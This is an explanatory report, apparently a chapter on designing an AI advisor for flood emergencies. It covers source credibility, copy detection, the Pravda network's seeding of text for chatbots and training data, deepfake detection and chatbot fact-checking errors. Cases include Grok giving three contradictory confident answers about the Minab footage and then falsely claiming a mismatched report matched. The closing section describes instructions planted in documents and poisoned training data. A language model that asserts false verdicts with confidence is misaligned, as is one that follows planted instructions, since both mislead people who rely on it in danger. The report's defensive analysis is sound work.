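Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, seem at first to contradict these results. They gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the sources' names changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

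The two findings are compatible because Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with one another, while Schuster and colleagues compared different kinds of source. A model may have learned that a government agency usually outranks an anonymous account without being able to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. Popularity mattered in both experiments. Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured newspapers with higher circulations and accounts with more followers.

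Preferring official sources would often help an advisor, but it would not have helped with the false report about Walters Dam, which came from a mayor and a state agency. The preference also relies on the sender's name, which anyone can type. Unless the system authenticates senders first, a model that prefers government sources may give more weight to a forged message headed "Dam Safety Office" than to a message from a genuine resident.

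The preference was also easy to overturn. When Schuster and colleagues showed the models a social media user's table twice, all 13 switched to favouring it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Identical tables from two different users had much the same effect. But when the researchers showed the table once, with both users named above it, the models still favoured the government's. The models were responding to the repeated text more than to the number of people reporting it.

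Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition reduced the problem but usually did not solve it. Further training worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it cut the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79%, and the model kept most of its original preference between sources. The experiment used invented facts in neat tables, so it is unknown how well the remedy would work on real emergency messages.

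Until tests on real messages show otherwise, an advisor should not rely on its language model to decide how much weight to give each source. An ordinary program can look up the sender's hit rate and false-report rate, record whether the callback succeeded and work out how old the observation is. It can then calculate the probability with Bayes' rule. The language model would extract what each person claims to have seen, and staff can check that against the original message.

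## Counting independent sources

Suppose four people post that the dam has broken, and each post has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the posts are independent, the ratios multiply to 81 and raise the probability of a breach from 1% to about 45%, well above the town's threshold. If the last three people copied the first, the town has only one piece of evidence, and the probability rises to about 3%. Posts are independent if, once we know whether the dam has broken, seeing one post does not change the probability of another.

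Even a small chance of copying matters, as a small chance of a shared fault did with the river gauges. Suppose each of the four would post such a message on 30% of nights with a breach and on 10% of similar nights without one, and there is a 1% chance that the other three repeat whatever the first one posts. The likelihood ratio of the four posts together drops from 81 to about 10, and the probability of a breach falls to about 9%, just below the threshold.

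### Tracing reports to their origin

The simplest way to find copies is to trace each report back to its origin. A repost leads to the original post, an article to the agency or witness it cites, and a caller to whoever told her. Reports with the same origin count as one source. In the Walters Dam alarm, for example, all three official sources may have relied on one mistaken report.

The earliest copy that staff can find may not be the original, because the author may have deleted the original or posted it in a private group. Staff can still find signs of copying in the posts themselves, and shared mistakes are especially useful. Suppose two posts both say that the breach is at the north gate, but the dam has no north gate. If 1% of witnesses would make that mistake, two independent witnesses would both make it in one case in 10,000. If one post is a copy of the other, both would contain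 it in one case in 100, so the shared mistake has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of copying. A correct detail that 80% of witnesses would mention has a ratio of only 1.25.

A long sentence repeated word for word across posts is strong evidence of copying, but a short one like "the dam has gone" is not, because many people would write it independently. Translating or rewriting a post can hide the shared wording while leaving its mistakes in place. Timing is harder to interpret. Witnesses to one event naturally post at about the same time, but accounts that repeatedly post the same claims in the same order, seconds apart, probably have one operator. Knowing who reads whom also helps. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes work that used Twitter's follower lists and reposts to estimate which users' reports depended on one another.

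Websites that share an internet address may have the same operator, though this evidence is weaker when the address belongs to a large hosting company with many unrelated customers. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, examined leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. They confirmed that 42 websites in the files existed, and almost all of them used the same Russian address. They also found that sites run by a partner of the agency credited pictures to an obscure Armenian reference site, although the pictures were available on Wikipedia, Shutterstock or social media. Like a shared mistake, an odd credit of this kind can suggest a common source.

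### Estimating reliability and truth together

Most people who post during a flood have no track record with the town. Truth discovery algorithms estimate how reliable each source is and which claims are true, using only the pattern of agreement and disagreement among sources. Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979 to estimate the error rates of observers. Wang and colleagues (2012) applied the idea to yes-or-no reports from people of unknown reliability, and reported that it did better than majority voting.

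Suppose five residents answer four questions about the flood.

| Question | Truth | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dot | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the river road flooded? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the power out in the east of town? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the bridge open? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has the dam broken? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

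The algorithm does not have the "Truth" column. In a simplified version, each resident has a single accuracy, and yes and no are equally likely at the start.

1. Start with the votes. Three of the five say that the dam has broken, so the probability is 60%. On each of the other questions, the majority answer gets 80%.
2. Score each resident by the average probability of the answers they gave. Ann and Ben score 70%, and the other three score 60%.
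3. Recalculate the answers with those scores. A resident who is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 70 / 30 = 2.33, and one who is right 60% of the time has 1.5. The odds that the dam has broken are 1.5³ / 2.33² = 0.62, a probability of 38%.
4. Repeat. Ann and Ben now score 82% and the others 57%, which lowers the probability of a breach to 10%.

The algorithm was able to overturn the majority after two rounds because Cal, Dot and Eve had each got a different earlier question wrong, while Ann and Ben had agreed with the majority every time.

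### When the majority is coordinated

Suppose that one person runs the accounts of Cal, Dot and Eve and uses them to answer the first three questions correctly. Everyone agrees on those questions, so the two groups differ only on the dam. After the vote, Ann and Ben score 85% and the false accounts 90%. The probability of a breach rises from 60% to 96% in the first round and to more than 99.99% in the second.

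Truth discovery algorithms measure a source's reliability by its agreement with the other sources, so a coordinated majority can make the honest minority look unreliable. Three faulty gauges out of five could similarly determine the median. When the majority is wrong, truth discovery does worse than a simple vote because it turns a three-to-two split into near certainty.

Researchers recognised early on that copying was a problem. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cited a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and false news of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, which both spread across many sources. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a way to detect copying from the answers alone, using the difference between shared mistakes and shared truths. Suppose each source is right 80%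 of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers.

| Answers from two sources | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16% | 40 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

The algorithm multiplies these ratios over all the questions two sources both answered to get a probability that one copies the other. It then gives less weight to answers that are probably copies, estimates the truth again and repeats. If it correctly merged Cal, Dot and Eve into one source, the probability of a breach would start at 33% and fall to 4% after one round.

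The algorithm might not merge them, though. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two independent sources will often make the same mistake, and the ratio of 40 drops to about 4. The algorithm must also identify which answers are wrong. Once the false accounts have captured it, it rates their answer about the dam as correct and no longer counts it as a shared mistake. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* adds that copying can be indirect, as when several sources copy one that is missing from the data. Staff therefore still need the evidence from wording, timing and shared addresses.

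Another remedy is an anchor, a source whose accuracy staff know and the algorithm is not allowed to change. Suppose Ann is the dam keeper, staff have reached her on her usual number, and they fix her accuracy at 99%. Against the same three false accounts, the probability of a breach falls to 57%, 48%, 29% and 7% over four rounds. But the algorithm accepts the false accounts' claim if Ann's accuracy is set at only 95%, or if it is 99% and the accounts' owner adds a fourth.

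New accounts cost almost nothing, so someone can create enough of them to outvote a trusted source even if its vote counts for more. Staff should therefore also limit the combined weight of all unidentified accounts, however many there are. They can add questions whose answers they have checked themselves, such as whether the bridge is open. This exposes careless accounts, but not one that lies only about the dam.

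### What public posts add in a disaster

Posts can arrive before any official report and from places with no instruments. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (Zhang, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which posts helped detect earthquakes, floods, wildfires and hurricanes early, track them and assess the damage. The review names credibility as a lasting barrier to using posts in emergency work and notes that posts do not represent everyone affected. A map of posts may be emptiest where the damage is worst, if a flood has cut the power and phone lines there.

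*A toolbox to deal with misinformation in disaster risk management* (Vicari, Komendatova and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2013 analysis of Twitter during the 2008 Mumbai attacks and the 2010 Toyota recall, which found that unclear sources, personal involvement and anxiety drove rumours. A 2020 study of Hurricanes Harvey and Irma found that authoritative sources, such as verified government accounts, were effective at debunking. These results are partly out of date because the posts were written before AI made forgery easy. Another study in the review, on COVID-19, found that mainstream sources did more than alternative ones to spread conspiracy theories on social media. A well-known outlet may therefore be repeating a claim it has not checked.

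The share of false or irrelevant posts in one disaster does not reliably predict the share in the next, because it depends on the platform, the language, the hour and the search terms. A search for "dam failure" will return old disasters, other dams and film clips. Staff can measure the share for their own search by labelling a sample from the last flood. If 10 of 200 posts are false, the true share for that search is probably between 3% and 9%. They should label copies separately, because 200 posts may contain only a dozen first-hand accounts.

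A model can also misread a genuine post. Zhang and colleagues trained one to rate damage as severe, mild, or little to none from a post's text and pictures. Training on explanations that people had checked raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 78.3%, so it still misjudged more than one post in five. That accuracy may be enough to decide where to send a crew, but it is weak support for ordering an evacuation.

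### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state claims, shows that many pages can share one origin. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the network at 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a French government agency's count of more than 190. According to Axios, the sites produce nothing original and take their material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

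Suppose a program gave each of 150 such sites a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is almost no evidence. Multiplying them would give a combined ratio of about 1.6 million. If the program treated the network as one source, the ratio would stay at 1.1.

Copies also reach sources that look independent. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, notes that X users attach to misleading posts, and chatbot answers. An advisor that retrieved a Pravda page, a Wikipedia article citing it and a chatbot's summary of both would still have only one source.

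Some researchers think that the network's real audience is AI. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, uses the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the group's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this as a "potential intent". The text could reach a model through retrieval or through its training data.

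### Seeding or data voids?

The best-known figure for this idea comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of 450 responses. NewsGuard had tested each chatbot on 15 claims, using three styles of prompt. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* adds that the chatbots refuted the claims in 48% of responses and gave no answer in 18%.

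In one prompt, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, although Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda stories, according to United24 Media. Since the Pravda network only republishes material, a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original Russian source. NewsGuard's test therefore shows that chatbots could be led to repeat claims that Pravda had carried, but not that Pravda caused them to do so.

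Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and for mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. In April 2025, they ran their own test, putting 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda's sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used them to support a false claim.

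All 34 cases of a Pravda link came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never produced one. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids caused the links, not grooming, because successful grooming should affect broad questions too.

Like copied posts, the 416 answers provide less evidence than their number suggests because they are not fully independent. Three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict in about 96% of repeated runs, so a second run added little. The answers also cover only 13 questions, and a different 13 might have given a noticeably different rate. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and say they cannot fully rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids. They think such a campaign is unlikely because the network copies everything,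 including stories that Western media cover well.

The two explanations are compatible, because seeding can explain why a bad page exists and a data void explains why a search returns it. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. The finding about narrow questions is the worrying part for an AI advisor, which might be asked something as narrow as "Has the dam above this town broken?"

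Later tests are consistent with this. Fact-checkers from four Nordic organisations, working together as EDMO NORDIS, tried twelve prompts in Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian and found that chatbots repeated Russian propaganda in some specific cases. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a test by the British think tank Demos that concerned a fake human rights foundation, not Pravda. Demos put 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles to five models in English, German and French. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked them in some way in 52%.

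Demos chose lurid claims from a single outlet, so its rate applies to questions about that outlet's stories and does not show how often ordinary users see them. OpenAI also objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. Current models may do better, but an advisor built on an older one could still have the same weakness.

### Text that reaches the training data

An operator can block a known bad website during retrieval, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These are still a tiny share of the about two billion items in each monthly release, but they could be a large share of the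 pages on an obscure subject.

DFRLab then gave a large open model from Meta the opening of an article to see whether it would complete the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a story about biological laboratories by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which the archive had stored at least 17 times. But it could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages, so being in the archive does not guarantee that the model has memorised an article. Most Pravda articles are newer than this model's training data, so the test could not show whether models have memorised them. DFRLab's statement that these articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers goes beyond this evidence.

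Developers can filter such pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM*, which describes a model built to serve European languages more equally, reports that the model's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This works for domains that someone has already identified.

### The Armenian test and the leaked plans

In March 2026, fake videos showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, the fact-checking unit of the Armenian outlet CivilNet asked four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that the chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

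The whole test had 504 answers about seven false stories, and a third of the answers were to neutral questions. Only 12 of those were wrong, 11 of them about the artists. On the other six stories, the chatbots gave one wrong answer to a neutral question out of 144. When the prompt told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, 53% of answers contained propaganda. That shows how readily the chatbots write propaganda on request, not how often they repeat it when a user asks for the facts.

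The test does not establish that the fake videos caused the 11 answers. The names Hovhannisyan and colleagues quote from the answers are Serj Tankian, Arto Tunçboyacıyan and Sati Spivakova, none of whom was in those videos. The chatbots may have invented the criticism or found it somewhere else. The question is also hard to answer with a confident no, because few pages record that an artist has *not* criticised a prime minister.

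According to Hovhannisyan and colleagues, leaked documents about the Social Design Agency describe a plan for tens of thousands of clone websites, whose text would also reach language models. Two other accounts of the leak support parts of this. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a "knowledge base" of more than 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, but does not mention chatbots. Baker and Bengani report that the German plan included a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. They also describe an April 2026 proposal for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with Russia-friendly changes, and found three such sites, which the sites' hosting company suspended on 9 June.

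These documents are good evidence of intent but poor evidence of success, because a contractor has reasons to impress its client, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence. Baker and Bengani confirmed 42 websites, far fewer than the tens of thousands. None of the chatbot tests has yet traced a false answer back to a planned page through retrieval or training.

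A town can protect itself without settling the dispute. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engine developers work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids in advance. The dam's operator could do the same by publishing a page that gives the state of the dam and the time of the last inspection, and updating it every few minutes during heavy rain. Staff should give the advisor the page's exact address beforehand, because someone able to clone Wikipedia could also clone this page.

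## Verifying photographs, video and audio

A video that seems to show the dam breaking raises three separate questions. Did AI make or alter the file? Does it show this dam tonight? Does it show a breach? Four items that might arrive during the flood would get different answers:

| Item | Did AI make or alter it? | Does it show this dam tonight? | Does it show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated video of the dam collapsing | Yes | No | Yes, an imaginary one |
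| News footage of another dam that failed in 2022 | No | No | Yes, but elsewhere |
| A resident's video of water pouring over the top | No | Yes | No |
| A resident's photo of a gap in the dam, sharpened with an AI tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the resident's photo of the gap is a reason to evacuate. A perfect AI detector would flag that photo, while passing the old news footage and the video of water going over the top. (Staff should still ask for the unsharpened original, because the tool may have invented some of the detail.)

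### Five checks in order

Staff should first look for the earliest copy of a picture or video. A reverse image search finds web pages with the same or a similar picture, and staff can search for a video using a few still frames. A copy from before the storm proves that the clip does not show the dam tonight. In March 2026, an X user posted a video of a missile hitting an apartment building and presented it as current footage from Israel. RTVE, in *¿Por qué haces caso a Grok?* (2026), traced the video to posts from 22 November 2024 and matched it to an Associated Press picture of a strike on Beirut. If a search finds nothing, the clip may still be old, because search engines do not cover private groups.

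After a reverse image search, staff should open the matching pages instead of relying on an AI summary of the results. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes searches for stills from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the summaries failed to recognise the fakery or contained other false claims. Google blamed the errors on the visual search results, not the summaries, which is another reason to check the matches.

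The earliest copy can also contain clues that are harder to find in later ones. In April 2026, a fake photo of a moon crater, supposedly from NASA's Artemis II mission, spread on Facebook. Most copies had the name of a page, "Science and Astro", in one corner. According to Full Fact's *‘Photo from Artemis II’ of moon crater with Earth in background* (2026), that page's own version clearly showed the watermark of Google's Gemini.

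The next check is to match landmarks with maps, satellite images and older photographs. RTVE traced a video of a burning building, supposedly in Tel Aviv, to the corner of Union Street and Gordon Street in Glasgow. At the dam, staff can compare the number of gates and the line of the hills with the operator's own pictures. A mismatch is strong evidence against the clip, but a match is weaker evidence for it, because the clip could be from another date or a forger could have started from a real photo of the dam.

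Shadows, weather and sound can help with the date and time. If a post on flat ground casts a shadow twice its height, the sun was about 27 degrees above the horizon. An online sun calculator gives the times when the sun was at that height at the dam on a given date. There may be no shadows during heavy rain, but a dry road would then show that the clip is old. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the noise of an explosion a kilometre away should arrive about three seconds after the flash. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) treats the lack of sound in a video of missile impacts as a clear sign of AI, but silence is weaker evidence because people also mute genuine clips.

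Staff should then look for a second view of the same scene, such as security camera footage or a video from the opposite bank. The two views should show things in the same locations, and neither should be a crop or mirror image of the other.

The last check is to contact the person who filmed the clip. For *No, these moon photos aren't from Artemis II*, Briceño (2026) asked an astrophotographer about colourful pictures that people were sharing as NASA's, and he confirmed that he had taken them himself from Earth. For the dam, staff can ask for the original file and for whatever the person filmed just before and after. Someone who copied the clip is unlikely to have either. A reply may take a while, so staff should send the message at the start and run the other checks while they wait. They should never ask a witness to go back and film more.

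Voice recordings have no landmarks or shadows to check, and software can now imitate a particular person's voice. If a recording seems to be of the dam keeper announcing a breach, staff can get better evidence by calling her on a known number than by listening to the file.

### Signed records and watermarks

Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed provenance record to each file. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

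1. The camera or program writes a record of what it did, such as taking the photo, cropping it or generating part of it with AI.
2. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changes the picture, the hash will no longer match.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that names the signer.

As with a signed gauge reading, a valid record proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. For example, a camera can take and sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

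Many websites and messaging apps remove the record when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot is a new file without it. Many phones and cameras never create one, so it is normal for a genuine clip to have no record. The standard is more useful for the town's own pictures, because the town can give its inspectors devices that sign each photo and have them send the original files directly.

A watermark is a mark in the picture or sound itself. It can be visible, like Gemini's, or invisible, like SynthID, which Google says it adds to content that its AI tools create. AFP's *AI Earth images drive Artemis mission conspiracy theories* (2026) describes fact-checkers using Google's detection tool to find SynthID in a suspicious image. A genuine watermark shows that someone used a particular company's tool, but not how much the tool changed. A resident may have used it only to brighten a dark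 photo, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo could run it through such a tool.

Cropping can remove a visible watermark. Invisible ones are harder to remove, but heavy compression or editing may weaken them until a detector cannot find them. A forger can also choose a tool that adds no watermark. If staff can detect a watermark in 30% of fakes and in no genuine clips, finding none lowers a 50% chance that a clip is fake only to 41%.

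### How accurate AI detectors are

AI detectors check the picture itself for traces of generation or editing. Many do well on pictures that researchers generated for a test, but an emergency service needs to know how well they do on pictures that people share.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues published such a test, *WildAIGC-Bench*, in October 2026. They collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They chose the images without a detector, and people verified every label. The table gives the results for 24 systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes flagged and the share of genuine photos passed, so guessing would score 50%.

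| Systems | Fakes flagged | Genuine photos flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors, average | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Six language models specialised in forensics, average | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| Eight general-purpose models, average | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Best single system, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 2% | 79% |

The general-purpose models may do worse in a new emergency, because some of their success came from knowledge of past events. One model, Kimi K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge isn't available while an emergency is still unfolding, for example when a dam may or may not hold. The models were also helped by the posts around the pictures. On 126 fakes that had circulated inside a larger post or collage, Gemini flagged 78% when given the whole post or collage and 60% when given only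 the picture. The collection also contains only fakes that somebody had already exposed, and those that nobody has exposed may be harder to detect.

Taking a vote among several detectors would help less than it seems, because they often miss the same fakes. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors answered "real". Small edits are a particular problem. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph, leaving most of it genuine, and submitted it as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard.

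Detectors do worse on video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and used nine AI video generators to create new continuations from the first frame of each. They then measured how often a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine clip. Seven conventional detectors had scored 68% to 99% on older public tests. On these videos, their average for each generator was between 44% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *DF26* (2026) reports a similar fall for two detectors, from 94% and 92% on an older test to 50% and 63% on its own test, which covers generators that were new to the detectors.

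Sharing makes fake videos even harder to detect. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a video as it passes through social media. Models trained to spot generated video flagged 46% of the fakes before the simulation and 1.4% after the full simulation. Human reviewers were also unreliable, recognising only 53% of the clips from commercial generators as fake.

Paid detection services may do better than free ones in most of these tests. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared in 2024.

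### What it means when a detector finds nothing

A detector much better than these might flag 90% of fakes and only 5% of genuine clips. If 1,000 clips arrived and half were fake, it would miss 50 of the 500 fakes and pass 475 of the 500 genuine clips. About 10% of the 525 unflagged clips would therefore be fake.

If 900 of the 1,000 clips are fake, the same detector misses 90 fakes and passes 95 genuine clips. An unflagged clip is now fake about 49% of the time, although the detector's error rates are unchanged. The table repeats the calculation for the average visual detector in Yu and colleagues' test.

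| Share of clips that are fake | Good detector: flagged clip is fake | Good detector: unflagged clip is fake | Average detector: flagged clip is fake | Average detector: unflagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 70% | 45% |
| 90% | 99% | 49% | 96% | 88% |

When fakes are rare, most flagged clips are genuine, even with the good detector. When half of the clips are fake, a clip that passes the average detector still has a 45% chance of being fake.

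The share of fakes can rise within hours if an emergency attracts forgers, so a pass from the detector may become weaker evidence that an item is real. Fact-checkers' figures are a poor guide to that share, because fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. The rest includes old footage with false captions, which an AI detector would pass.

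### Grok and the girls' school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 160 people, most of them children. Footage spread on X, and users asked Grok where it came from. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, collected three different answers about one video, all from within about a day:

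1. It showed a Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014.
2. It showed an attack on a school in Kabul, Afghanistan, in 2021.
3. It was recent and showed the school in Minab.

Only the third answer was right, but Grok gave all three with the same confidence. Someone who asked once could not know that other people were getting different answers. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar story, Grok linked to a 2014 news report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. It then wrote that everything matched, including a silver car.

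The ordinary procedure gave a clear result. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building in the footage to a location in Minab. Open's *Grok e la strage in Iran* (2026) compared the footage with pictures from the Kabul attack, including those in a New York Times article that Grok had cited as its source, and found that the buildings were completely different.

Asking the same question several times can expose this kind of inconsistency, but a consistent answer can also be wrong. After strikes on Tehran, a genuine video showed fire running along a city boulevard. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire in California. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Grok repeated this after users posted footage of the real wildfire and X's head of product told it to revise its answer.

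The wording of a question also affected the answer. ASL19, a group that works with the Persian-language fact-checkers Factnameh, describes Grok's replies to questions about an AI-generated video of missiles falling on a city. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, and linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that users should avoid asking "Is this real?" and ask only about what is visible, such as the text on a sign.

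That is sensible advice for an AI advisor too, but staff still need to check the answers. ASL19 also reports that Grok misread the writing on a picture of a missile as "Death to Israel". DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found the same fault a year earlier. Grok reported that an AI-generated video of a ruined airport contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

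Grok did better when it could find a professional check. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh by 8 April, and gives examples in which Factnameh's checks helped Grok answer correctly. The count does not show what share of those replies were right. In the first hour of a flood, there is also no published check for Grok to find. Grok was still making mistakes in September 2026, when it repeatedly accepted an altered photo from a White House dinner that ChatGPT and Gemini rejected, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

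### Full Fact's trial

The Grok cases are probably among the worst, because they are the ones journalists noticed. Full Fact tested chatbots more regularly, including ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. Its staff asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had published an article on the subject. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Several entries cover more than one chatbot, so the total number of wrong answers was higher.

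Grok described an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, posted with a false caption, was AI-generated. Both chatbots repeated these errors after Full Fact had published its corrections. Five of the six later errors were repeats. A published correction can help, as it did in the two cases where chatbots cited Full Fact's checks, but it does not reliably prevent errors.

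The trial shows what kinds of error to expect, but not how often they happen, because Full Fact does not say how many questions staff asked. The 39 errors would be a rate of 39% if staff asked 100 questions, but about 1% if they asked 4,000. The fall from 33 errors to 6 also does not show that the corrections worked, because staff may have asked fewer questions after publication.

For Full Fact's next project, staff put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks, collecting about 7,700 answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report on the project, and TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes its design. The chatbots were usually right, though some gave different answers on different days. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had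 replaced him. The questions covered public facts, such as whether voters need identification, so good results are weak evidence of how well a chatbot can verify a video of a dam.

### When people dismiss genuine evidence

Some users cited Grok's wrong answer about Minab as proof that no one had bombed the school, Open reports. El Colombiano's *Alucinaciones de la IA Grok y verificación periodística desatan polémica* describes supporters of Israel and the United States using the answer to accuse news organisations of spreading false information. In 2025, Grok misidentified a genuine AFP photo of a malnourished girl in Gaza as a 2018 picture of a Yemeni child. RTÉ reports that a French lawmaker then faced public accusations of disinformation for sharing it.

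A fake can also be used to discredit something real. The image in which AFP found a SynthID watermark showed two pictures of the Earth, supposedly taken 54 years apart, with identical clouds over Africa. People shared it as evidence that NASA had faked its Artemis II photos, but neither picture was the astronauts' photo.

These cases show that people dismiss genuine evidence, but they do not show how much of that doubt comes from the spread of fakes. Many of those who denied the Minab strike had political reasons to do so and might have denied it even if fakes were rare. Jeremy Carrasco, an expert on AI content, told Mother Jones (2026) that common and convincing fakes lead people to doubt everything, including authentic footage. That is plausible, but it is only his opinion. The evidence is firmer about the tools people turn to when in doubt. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots misidentify images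 they created* cites a Columbia University test in which seven leading AI systems could not verify any of ten authentic news photos.

Some extra doubt is reasonable now that fakes are easy to make, but it is a mistake to treat unverified material as false. A clip that staff know nothing about should leave the estimated probability of a breach roughly unchanged. The advisor should label the clip "unverified", as it would a satellite signal that it could not check.

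One clip flagged as fake should not discredit the rest. If a dam breaks and twenty residents post genuine videos, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of them, assuming its errors are independent. Staff who took that flag as proof of a hoax would leave residents in danger from the flood.

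## Protecting a language model from misleading documents

Misleading text can affect an AI advisor's answer in three ways. The model can accept a false statement in a document, such as "the dam has failed". It can also follow an instruction in a document, such as one to ignore every other document, as if the operator had written it. And developers can train the model on false material months before anyone asks it about the dam.

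Planting text in training data is the slowest way to mislead a model. Someone who planted text last year could not have known which dam would be in trouble tonight, so the text is more likely to distort background facts, such as who runs the dam or which number to call. Staff cannot remove planted text from a finished model, and it is unclear from the tests of the Pravda network how much such text changes answers. But staff can have an ordinary program take names, maps and phone numbers from the town's records, so that the advisor does not depend on the model's memory.

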